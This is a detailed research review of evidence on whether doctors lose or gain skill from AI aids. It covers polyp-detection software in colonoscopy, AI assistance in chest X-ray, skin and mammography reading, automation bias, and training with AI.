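*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, which published the study, printed responses in December 2025. In a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that the doctors were reallocating their skill. When software reliably spots polyps, doctors may spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and judging what they find. In this report's terms, that would be deskilling in one part of the job and reskilling in another.

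This is possible, but the Polish data don't support it. If the doctors had become better at exposing the bowel wall, they should have done especially well with the software on, but their assisted ADR was only 25.3%. They should also have kept some of the benefit with the software off.

Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in the same set of letters, worry more about trainees and about sessile serrated lesions. They point out that current systems do not warn doctors who withdraw the camera too quickly or leave part of the bowel wall unseen. The study's researchers agreed that deskilling might be worse for serrated lesions, which take more mental effort to detect, but they had not counted these lesions in the ADR.

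Both letters recommend regular work with the AI off, but the Polish doctors were already working without AI in nearly half of their examinations, and the ADR fell in those examinations. If the fall was real deskilling, frequent unassisted work did not prevent it. If it came from a change of patients, the study gives no reason to schedule such work. Practice with feedback on what the doctor missed might do more than switching the software off, but the study did not test this. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track assisted and unassisted performance separately, which is sensible because a good aid hides a decline in the person using it.

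In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori compared their result with the decline in manual flying that Haslbeck and Hoermann found among long-haul pilots. But they called their study hypothesis-generating and said the field needed better studies to determine whether the effect was real. That is a fair description of the evidence. The comparison with pilots is loose, because Haslbeck and Hoermann measured differences in practice that had built up over years.

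The Polish researchers also concluded that many randomised trials of CADe may exaggerate its benefit. In these trials, the same doctors work with and without the software, so if using it makes them worse without it, the unassisted group does worse than ordinary care would. In the later period of the Polish study, the software seems to have raised the ADR from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both rates are below the 28.4% recorded before the software arrived. Zhou replies that one would have to check each trial's design to know whether its doctors had already used the software. A study with separate control hospitals, such as the US study described below, avoids the problem.

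### Three years in Japan

One Japanese centre put CADe systems in half of its endoscopy rooms from January 2021 to December 2023. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed the same doctors in both kinds of room. They matched patients from rooms with CADe to similar patients from rooms without it, which left 2,356 in each group. They excluded examinations by novices.

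The researchers divided the doctors into high detectors, whose ADR before CADe arrived was 25% or more, and low detectors. They followed each group with a cumulative sum, a running score that compares successes and failures with a target rate. Plotted on a graph, the score forms a steady line that bends when performance changes.

Over the three years, both groups improved when they worked with CADe. In the rooms without it, the high detectors also improved, and the low detectors showed no significant change. The high detectors' improvement is notable because regression to the mean should have lowered their scores, as it may have done in the best Polish centres. The researchers suggest that the high detectors learned from the software and carried the skill over to unassisted work, which would be upskilling.

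The study cannot show that CADe caused the improvement, because every doctor used it and three years is long enough for doctors to improve anyway. Without a comparison group of similar doctors who never used CADe, the study also cannot rule out deskilling. CADe might have slowed an improvement that would otherwise have been larger. The study does make it unlikely that a fall as large as the Polish one would last for as long as doctors alternate between working with AI and without it.

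Henry and East also noticed that adenomas of 6 mm and larger, high-grade adenomas (those with the most abnormal cells) and cancers were significantly more common in the group without CADe. The figures for high-grade adenomas were 4.6% without CADe and 3.0% with it, and those for cancers were 1.8% and 0.7%. Henry and East suggest that the software may distract doctors from dangerous lesions by drawing attention to trivial ones.

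These percentages probably exaggerate the difference. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers give the counts: 79 high-grade adenomas and 31 cancers without CADe, and 72 and 16 with it. Each group had 2,356 patients, so high-grade adenomas were about equally common per patient. The counts match the percentages only if they were divided by about 1,700 without CADe and 2,400 with it, so the percentages seem to be shares of all the lesions found. If so, dangerous lesions made up a smaller share in the CADe group partly because doctors there found more harmless ones.

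The difference in cancers remains, at nearly two to one, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, and a doctor is unlikely to overlook something that size because of a box around a small polyp. The researchers attribute the difference to unmeasured differences between the patients, which is more plausible but means that the matching was imperfect. If sicker patients tended to be examined in the rooms without CADe, the doctors' unassisted ADR would overstate their skill. This could have hidden a decline, but only if the imbalance grew over the three years.

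### Before, during and after in Norway

The Norwegian study is the only one of the three in which researchers took the software away altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three outpatient clinics between November 2021 and June 2025 and analysed 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without CADe, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Mori is also an author of the Polish study, so the disagreement between the two is not between rival research groups.

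The researchers calculated the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger, judging its size by eye against an instrument. Norway's national register uses this measure because it needs no laboratory result. Unlike ADR, which the researchers did not use, it includes serrated lesions but misses the smallest adenomas.

| Doctors | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe | Odds ratio, after against before (95% confidence interval) |
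|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Experienced doctors, defined as those who had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies, had a detection rate that hardly changed in any phase. The small fall from 28.3% to 27.2% may partly reflect a change in the patients. Fewer patients in the last phase came for surveillance after earlier polyps or cancer, and doctors find polyps in about half of such patients. Based on the study's figures, changes in the reasons for examination would account for about half of the fall.

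The inexperienced doctors did much better with CADe and lost most of the gain without it. Their rate of 36.3% in the last phase makes it look as if they kept more than half of the gain, because two doctors with higher rates performed more than half of the group's examinations. Three doctors who had begun with rates below 30% performed only 56 between them. A model that allows for differences between doctors gives an odds ratio of 1.03, which is almost no lasting change. The researchers had predicted that the benefit would persist after CADe was gone, so this result counts against upskilling as well as deskilling. Studies of trainees who learn with CADe from the start, covered in a later section, are a better test of never-skilling.

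The averages hide large differences among the experienced doctors, three of whom got worse and three better. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, though the second figure comes from only 47 examinations. Six doctors are too few to tell whether some kinds of people tend to lose skill or the differences are due to chance. The Norwegian study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used CADe, so, as in Japan, natural improvement could have offset a loss.

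### Whether the results conflict

For experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12 excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69. The Norwegian data are therefore hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the Polish one, but they are compatible with a smaller fall. An odds ratio of 0.76, the low end of the interval, would have lowered these doctors' rate from 28.3% to about 23%.

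The Polish estimate is also uncertain, and its interval of 0.53 to 0.89 overlaps the Norwegian one. If the true effect were the same in both countries, a difference at least this large between the two estimates would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Both results are compatible with an odds ratio of around 0.8, which would still be a substantial loss for patients. The Norwegian result makes a large effect less likely but does not refute the Polish study.

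The two studies also measured different things:

- The Polish doctors could have become worse at finding adenomas smaller than 5 mm, which the Norwegian measure would miss. Small adenomas account for much of what CADe adds, so they are also where one would expect doctors to rely on it most.
- The Polish doctors were still using CADe on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear after the software is gone. If unassisted work suffers because doctors have got used to having help, that is what one would expect. The Norwegian study averages over the whole last phase, so a dip that lasted a few weeks could have gone unnoticed.
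- The experienced Norwegian doctors may not have relied on CADe at all, since they found no more polyps with it. Some doctors in the study disliked the sound it made. An aid that a doctor ignores can hardly replace the doctor's own practice.

The last explanation is weaker than it first appears, because the Polish doctors did not clearly benefit from their software either. The amount of exposure also fits badly with skill loss through disuse. The experienced Norwegian doctors averaged 181 examinations each with CADe, compared with about 39 in the Polish data, and the Japanese doctors alternated for three years. If skill faded for lack of practice, the decline should have been smallest in Poland.

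A temporary drop in effort on days without the software, together with a change in patients, fits the three studies better than lasting deskilling does. But this explanation came after the results, and the studies differed in patients, software and measures. A 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the current studies of deskilling inconsistent.

### The veterans' hospitals

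*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) is the largest recent study of CADe, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration (VA). The study compared 42 randomly selected facilities that received CADe devices from the VA with 97 others. The ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with CADe and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the rest.

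The study is relevant to the Polish researchers' worry about trials. The doctors at the control facilities had not received the devices, so the benefit of about five percentage points cannot come from a control group deskilled by using them. At the facilities that did receive the devices, the ADR with CADe available was also higher than before, the reverse of what happened in Poland. Doctors with high and low starting rates improved by similar amounts.

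All of this evidence concerns assisted performance, which could have risen even if the doctors' own skill had declined. The researchers had no record of which examinations used CADe, so they could not identify the unassisted ones at the facilities that had it. They say the effect on deskilling remains undetermined.

In a survey of 124 of the doctors, about three-quarters said they used CADe in more than 80% of screening and surveillance examinations, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much (GI & Hepatology News, *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*). These doctors get far less unassisted practice than the Polish or Japanese doctors did. An editorial published with the study warned that CADe could be a crutch for trainees, hiding their lack of skill until the tool is taken away (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*).

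Newer randomised trials also measure how CADe affects current results, and they show smaller benefits where doctors are already good:

- In a trial that *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* summarises, with 1,373 participants analysed, the ADR was 54.7% with CADe and 53.9% without.
- *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* found more adenomas per examination with the software, but the extra ones were mostly tiny, and the ADR did not rise significantly.
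- *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* found no added benefit among very experienced doctors.

The trial in private practices provides a little evidence against widespread deskilling. Its doctors found more adenomas without the software than the researchers had assumed when they planned the trial. If using CADe on some patients quickly made doctors worse with others, one might have expected a low rate. But the researchers had only guessed at these doctors' ability, so this is much weaker evidence than a comparison with a rate measured before the trial.

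No randomised trial has yet shown that CADe reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, so both the benefit of CADe and the harm from deskilling are uncertain. If the software mostly helps doctors find tiny adenomas that would never have become cancer, missing them without it may do patients little harm. The detection rate for advanced adenomas did not change in Poland, which is mildly reassuring, but the estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

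Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, with doctors switching between periods with and without AI. The VA could have run an even clearer test, because it had 42 facilities that had used CADe and 97 that had not, all chosen at random. Switching the devices off for a few weeks and comparing the doctors' unassisted ADRs with those at the control facilities would have measured deskilling directly, since any changes in patients would have affected both groups alike. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that the VA used the study's results in deciding to buy CADe for all its facilities, which leaves it without a control group.

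## Which radiologists and dermatologists gain from AI assistance

Most research on doctors and AI measures how well doctors perform with AI assistance. This shows how well they judge an aid's advice, which is a large part of any supervisor's job, but not whether their own skill has grown or shrunk. AI helps some radiologists and dermatologists much more than others and makes some perform worse, and researchers have had trouble predicting which doctors it will help.

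### Chest X-rays

The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment with 227 radiologists, which Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) describe in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2023. Most worked for companies that read images remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays of 324 past patients, giving the probability of each possible finding and saying whether it needed follow-up. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, or both.

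The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays but could not use patients' clinical histories. Many chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each answer with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average, while seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The predictions did influence the radiologists, moving their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when it gave an intermediate one. Its predictions also helped radiologists who were uncertain and hurt those who were already confident that nothing was there. Overall, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI's predictions.

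In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) used data on 140 of these radiologists and 15 findings to try to find out who gained. They measured error as the gap between a radiologist's probability and the experts', on a scale from 0 to 100. With AI, one radiologist's average error fell by 1.4 points and another's rose by 1.3. Average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so effects of this size could change how radiologists ranked.

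When the researchers split the radiologists by how much the AI had helped them, the upper half had gained 0.47 points on average and the lower half had lost 0.36. They then tried to predict the gain from years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools. The radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and those predicted to gain less improved by 0.09. A hospital that used these characteristics to decide who should get the AI would do no better than chance.

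### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues looked for reasoning errors that could explain why a good AI did not help. In the statistical model that best fits their data, radiologists give the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it should have and treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both are based on the same X-ray.

The second error can push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 1,000 patients have X-rays, and 100 of the patients have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a hazy patch on 100 of the X-rays, and half of those patients have pneumonia, so she puts the probability at 50% whenever she sees a patch. The AI uses the same patches but is better at distinguishing which ones indicate pneumonia. It puts the probability at 70% for 50 of these patients and 30% for the other 50. Its estimates are accurate, because 35 of the first group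 and 15 of the second have pneumonia.

Now she sees a patch and the AI's estimate is 30%. She should lower her own estimate to 30%, because the AI's estimate already takes the patch into account. Instead, she treats it as independent evidence. Only 10% of all the patients have pneumonia, so 30% looks to her like a further sign of it, and she raises her own estimate.

If she gave this supposed new evidence its full weight, she would multiply the odds by 3.9 and reach 79%. With the low weight that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she reaches 59%. Her estimate was 20 points too high without the AI and is 29 points too high with it, even though the AI was right.

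In this example, her reluctance to trust the AI makes her error smaller. Telling radiologists to trust AI more would make this error larger unless they also learned to allow for the overlap. She would need to judge whether 30% is high or low for an X-ray with a patch like this one, rather than for patients in general.

The real radiologists behaved similarly. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they reported higher probabilities with it than without it, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. They did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, which suggests that the pattern isn't due to a general unwillingness to lower estimates, perhaps for fear of being sued, a possibility Agarwal and colleagues considered. The researchers had not registered their model in advance, so the model's explanation is less certain than the finding that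 AI did not help on average.

They conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, hospitals should give cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

### Skin disease

AI raised average accuracy much more in two large experiments on skin disease. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 302 people from 41 countries sorted images of pigmented spots into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with help. Of these, 169 were qualified dermatologists, and most of the rest were trainees or general practitioners. When they saw the AI's probability for each diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

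The least experienced gained most, but the correlation between experience and gain was only −0.18, which means that experience accounts for about 3% of the variation. Confidence mattered as well. Experts gained about 13 points when they were unsure of their first answer and nothing when they were confident. (The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered, which is a rough guide.)

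The assisted participants did about as well as the AI alone, which averaged 77.7% across the seven diagnoses on a standard test. The test used a different mix of images, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many participants could have done as well by copying the AI.

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, compared specialists with generalists. Their experiment included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors, who diagnosed photographs of 46 diseases, mostly inflammatory ones such as eczema and Lyme disease. Doctors typed up to three diagnoses, then saw one suggestion from an AI and could add it to their list, make it their first choice or reject it. Most of the images showed one of eight main diseases, for which the results were:

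| Measure | Dermatologists, without and with AI | Primary-care doctors, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 27% and 36% | 13% and 22% |
| Any listed diagnosis correct | 37% and 60% | 17% and 47% |

The AI's first choice was right 47% of the time, and it was about equally accurate on light and dark skin. But using it widened the gap between primary-care doctors' accuracy on light and dark skin by five percentage points. Their accuracy rose by nine points on average, so it must still have improved on dark skin, but by less than on light skin. The gap did not grow significantly among dermatologists.

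Groh and colleagues suggest that an AI suggestion prompts a doctor to consider a disease, but the doctor still has to know whether to rule it out. Generalists may know too little about how diseases look on dark skin to make that judgment. Without AI, primary-care doctors in the same experiment who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. An aid that is fair by itself can therefore have unequal effects when doctors use it.

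### Whether novices gain most

Whether novices gain most depends partly on how one measures the gain. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, generalists and dermatologists both gained nine percentage points in the accuracy of their first choice. Relative to their starting accuracy, the generalists gained 69% and the dermatologists 33%. If a correct diagnosis anywhere on the list counts, the generalists also gained more in percentage points, 30 compared with 23.

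The results also depend on the range of experience among participants. The skin studies included people with little or no specialist training, while everyone in the chest X-ray study was a professional radiologist. The gain from AI could easily differ between a family doctor and a dermatologist, but not between a radiologist with five years' practice and one with fifteen.

Other studies of radiologists are no clearer. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (2024), a contest with 111 participants, average scores started just under 600 and rose with AI by 20 points for junior doctors, 25 for intermediate doctors and 17 for senior doctors. Everyone read the first 50 images without AI and the second 50 with it, so some of the gain may have come from practice or easier images. *The virtual reference radiologist* (2024) found the largest gains among inexperienced radiologists, but the overall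 improvement, from 75.4% to 78.3%, was not statistically significant.

Regression to the mean explains some of the apparent gains among weaker doctors. A radiologist who scores badly without AI through bad luck will probably do better on the next reading, even if the AI doesn't help. The same effect may have exaggerated the fall at the best Polish colonoscopy centres.

Yu and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. When they calculated skill and gain from the same cases, each extra point of unassisted error was associated with about 0.36 points more gain, a highly significant relationship, but it was no longer significant when they used separate cases for the two. Radiologists who were better without AI were still better with it. Comparisons by job or years of experience, as in the skin studies, avoid this effect because they do not sort people by test scores.

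A newer analysis, Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), suggests that weaker radiologists may gain more after all, if their confidence matches their accuracy. Martin used all 227 radiologists and converted their probabilities into yes-or-no answers. He measured skill on cases other than the one being compared, and calibration by how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched the share of answers that were right.

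Accuracy rose by only about half a percentage point with AI, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those one standard deviation less accurate gained about 0.7 points more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 points more. These differences are small in absolute terms but as large as the average gain.

Good calibration could plausibly help, because a radiologist who knows when she is likely to be wrong also knows when to take advice. But the result is fragile. Neither association was significant when Martin limited the analysis to 140 radiologists, though the smaller sample may be the reason. These were probably much the same radiologists whom Yu and colleagues had studied. The link with calibration was also not significant when he used a more detailed measure. And calibration here concerns a radiologist's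 confidence in her own answers, so she could be well calibrated and still have no idea how far to trust the AI.

### When the advice is wrong

Yu and colleagues found that the quality of the AI's advice on a case predicted its effect better than any information they had about the radiologists. When the AI's probability estimate was within 20 points of the experts', radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their average error rose by 16.8 points. The AI was that far off in only 371 of more than 176,000 assessments.

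The direction of the AI's error also mattered. Radiologists improved by 2.7 points when the AI's estimate was 20 to 40 points too low, but got worse by 2.9 when it was too high by the same amount. Perhaps radiologists usually overestimate the chance of a rare finding, so their estimates become more accurate even when the AI's is too low. Yu and colleagues caution against inferring a psychological cause from these results.

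An experiment on mammograms shows how strongly wrong advice can mislead even experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested grade that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

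| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at every level of experience showed automation bias. They had suggestions throughout, so the drop combines the help from right answers with the harm from wrong ones. Sánchez adds that the figures describe responses to supposed AI advice, not to a tool in actual use.

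An accurate aid can hide differences in skill between people, as well as one person's decline. Very experienced radiologists were less than three points better than inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was right, but 26 points better when it was wrong. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in this test, the experts would be almost ten points ahead overall. That lead would shrink to less than four points if only 5% were wrong and everyone responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the test. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would then see little reason to pay for experts, although they would still be far better at catching the AI's mistakes.

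Experience gave more protection against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. The AI falsely marked some normal blood vessels as aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time with or without AI. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition, too few to show that experts are immune.

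Tschandl and colleagues also tested a faulty AI by replacing its first choice with a random wrong diagnosis whenever that choice was right. A median gain of 9.5% became a median loss of 6.3%, and every experience group did worse. With the unaltered AI, the least experienced participants had tended to accept advice that contradicted their first answer even when they were confident in it, while experts were more willing to keep theirs. Novices who benefit from deferring to a good AI will therefore be harmed by the same habit when the AI is faulty.

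Wrong advice did much less harm in the experiment by Groh and colleagues. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of dermatologists' and primary-care doctors' first choices fell by only 1.2 percentage points, not a statistically significant drop. Doctors replaced a correct first choice with a wrong suggestion less than 2% of the time. This is partly because few of their first choices were correct to begin with, only about a quarter for dermatologists and an eighth for primary-care doctors.

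The doctors also saw the correct diagnosis after each image, so they could learn how far to trust the AI, and some evidence suggests that they did. The researchers gave half the doctors an artificially improved AI that was right 84% of the time, without telling anyone how accurate either version was. When both versions made the same suggestion for an image, doctors with the better one were seven percentage points more likely to accept it, in both professions. Doctors in ordinary practice rarely get such quick feedback, and a radiologist may never learn that a scan she passed as normal contained a tumour.

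### The form of the advice

Whether an AI helps can depend on how it presents its advice. Tschandl and colleagues tested two formats from the same AI, a single probability that a spot was malignant and a set of similar images with known diagnoses. Neither improved accuracy. Participants had to choose among seven diagnoses, and a probability of malignancy does not distinguish one benign condition from another. Comparing images took about 16 seconds, over three times as long as reading a list of probabilities, and participants used the images less as the test went on.

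Participants also saw how 511 earlier human raters had voted, and these votes did raise accuracy. The format of the advice may therefore have mattered as much as whether it came from a machine.

Groh and colleagues found that the order of buttons affected how doctors used the AI and how accurate they were. The option to make the AI's suggestion their first choice appeared at the top of the list for some doctors and at the bottom for others. Doctors who saw it at the bottom used it less often, and their first choices with AI were less accurate, by 12 points among dermatologists and 7 among primary-care doctors. The 12-point difference was larger than dermatologists' average gain from the AI, which was nine points.

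These results make it harder to say that a particular doctor gains from AI. A doctor who did badly in one experiment might have done well with a different layout, AI or set of images.

### Screening trials and routine use

The AI in the chest X-ray experiment dates from 2019, and the skin cancer study appeared in 2020. Since then, hospitals have tested newer systems on very large numbers of patients, especially in breast screening. Those trials measure whole screening programmes more than individual doctors.

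The largest randomised evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI sorted the mammograms by risk, and usually only the high-risk ones went to two radiologists. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

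Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI cut radiologists' reading by 44%. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal result, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI was not substantially worse.

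Studies in other countries have found similar improvements in detection. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports that radiologists in a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI and 5.7 without, while recalling about the same share of women for further tests. In Denmark the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI. Neither comparison was randomised, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) urges caution about gains measured in before-and-after comparisons.

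These results do not contradict the chest X-ray experiment, although they seem far better. MASAI used AI partly to decide which mammograms a second radiologist should read, so detection could have improved even if no radiologist got better at weighing the AI's advice. The trial shows that the programme improved, but it does not show which radiologists gained, because Gommers and colleagues break down the results by the women's age, breast density and type of cancer, not by radiologist.

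Some programmes delay combining the radiologists' judgments with the AI's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This method found more cancers than ordinary double reading. That fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists are bad at combining an AI's estimate with their own, although the people in the discussion still have to decide whether the AI is right.

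Better AI will still work better in some places than in others. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Google's mammography AI found 54.1% of cancers in past British screening records, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, with slightly more false alarms. Both figures are low because the count included cancers that appeared in the following 39 months. But when the researchers ran the system at 12 sites, they had to reset its threshold for raising an alarm because the new images differed too much from the old ones. A radiologist who has learned how far to trust an AI in one hospital may have to relearn this in another hospital or after an update.

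*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) is one of the few studies that follow individual radiologists long enough to see how their trust in AI changes. It tracked nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced a US-approved AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Individuals still differed widely, with some rejecting half of its positive findings and others accepting nearly all of them.

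Radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, in which case the change is an improvement. They may also have checked less carefully, especially as each radiologist's monthly scans nearly doubled. Agreement with the AI would rise in either case. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but it has many causes, so a modest rise in diagnostic errors might not show up in it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need independent diagnoses for a sample of scans, so they could check whether radiologists had become less likely to reject the AI's findings when it was wrong.

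## Learning from AI and later performance without it

After a year of working with an AI aid, a doctor may be better at her job even when the aid is switched off. She may also have learned less than she would have without it. Few studies have tested people after the AI was removed, most of those were small, and their results are mixed. The results may differ partly because some aids give the answer while a person is still working, and others respond only after the person has made an attempt.

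### Answers during the task and feedback after it

When a trainee is learning to find polyps, ordinary computer-aided detection (CADe) software draws a box as soon as a polyp comes into view, often before she has noticed it. She removes the polyp but never learns whether she would have seen it herself. The software could instead wait until she had declared a stretch of bowel clear, and then show her what she had missed. She would see the same polyps either way, but she would search unaided and learn where her search had failed only if the software waited.

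Learning theory predicts that she will learn more from the second arrangement. People remember an answer better if they produced it themselves than if someone gave it to them, which psychologists call the generation effect. A learner who has committed to an answer can also find out that it was wrong, and why. Research on movement skills supports this prediction. According to the guidance hypothesis, feedback throughout practice improves performance during practice, but learners come to depend on it and do worse when it stops.

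In theory, showing trainees the answer is sometimes better than withholding it. Complete beginners often know too little to make a sensible attempt, so they may learn more from studying a worked solution. Boxes around polyps on the screen could therefore help a trainee who has never seen a flat polyp, but hinder the learning of one who has already seen fifty.

### Six new endoscopists

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, followed six doctors at one Polish centre after they finished their colonoscopy training. Each doctor had performed at least 500 supervised examinations. Three had done theirs with computer-aided detection (CADe) and three without it. The researchers analysed the first 1,000 examinations each doctor performed independently and without CADe.

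| Measure | Trained with CADe | Trained without CADe |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one adenoma (ADR) | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Found at least one sessile serrated lesion | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Found at least one advanced adenoma | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Time spent withdrawing the camera | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in advanced adenomas. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in ADR was 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points. That range is too narrow as a measure of the effect of training, because it was calculated as if each of the 6,000 examinations were separate evidence, when only six people were trained.

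A thousand patients are enough to measure one doctor's ADR to within about three points, but the measurement doesn't show why her ADR is high. She may have learned from the software, had a good mentor or always had sharp eyes, and data from another thousand patients would not help to tell these explanations apart.

New endoscopists differ a lot in any case, with trainees' ADRs ranging from 14% to 36% in earlier research cited by Orzeszko and colleagues. A standard deviation of five points in new doctors' true ADRs would be modest for such a range. With that much variation, and if CADe had no effect on learning, two random groups of three doctors would still differ by at least as much as these two did about one time in five, however many patients they examined. Allowing for the same variation widens the confidence interval for the effect of training to about −3 to 14 points.

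If 60 doctors had examined the same 6,000 patients, 100 each, a gap this large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. With six doctors, even a result in which every member of one group outperformed every member of the other would prove little. There are 20 ways to assign six people to two groups of three, and two of them produce that result, so it would occur by chance in one study out of ten.

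The two groups may also have differed in ways other than their use of CADe. The study was retrospective, and the researchers had no record of the doctors' ADRs during training. Several mentors had taught the trainees, and other research has found that trainees detect more adenomas when their supervisors are good at detecting them.

The averages could also hide an early drop in performance, since a doctor who missed many polyps in her first weeks without the boxes could have recovered long before her thousandth examination. The researchers excluded any later examinations with CADe, so some doctors may have kept using it on other days.

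If CADe did help, it may have taught trainees a habit of looking closely more than an ability to recognise polyps. The doctors trained with it took almost a minute longer to inspect the bowel, although inspection time was missing for 38% of examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the software's frequent false alarms were useful because trainees had to check each area it marked and so learned to look closely. If so, training with CADe was partly practice in judging suggestions, which is quite different from simply receiving answers.

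The result is better evidence against severe never-skilling than for upskilling. All three doctors trained with CADe reached the minimum standard without it, which would be surprising if the software usually stopped people from learning to find polyps. But the result doesn't show whether they learned more than they would have by training without CADe, and the inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian study kept no clear gain once they stopped using it.

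### Trainees tested with the AI on

Many studies described as being about AI and training measure only performance with AI assistance. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*. Computer-aided detection (CADe) raised the adenoma detection rate by about seven percentage points while it was running. They conclude that this result does not establish that training with CADe produces more competent independent endoscopists.

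Other papers are less careful to distinguish performance with AI from learning. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a scoping review, describes a study in which trainees reading brain scans reached the correct diagnosis 55% of the time with AI and 30% without it. The review treats this as a sign of AI's educational potential, but trainees could get the same result by copying the AI's answers without learning anything from them.

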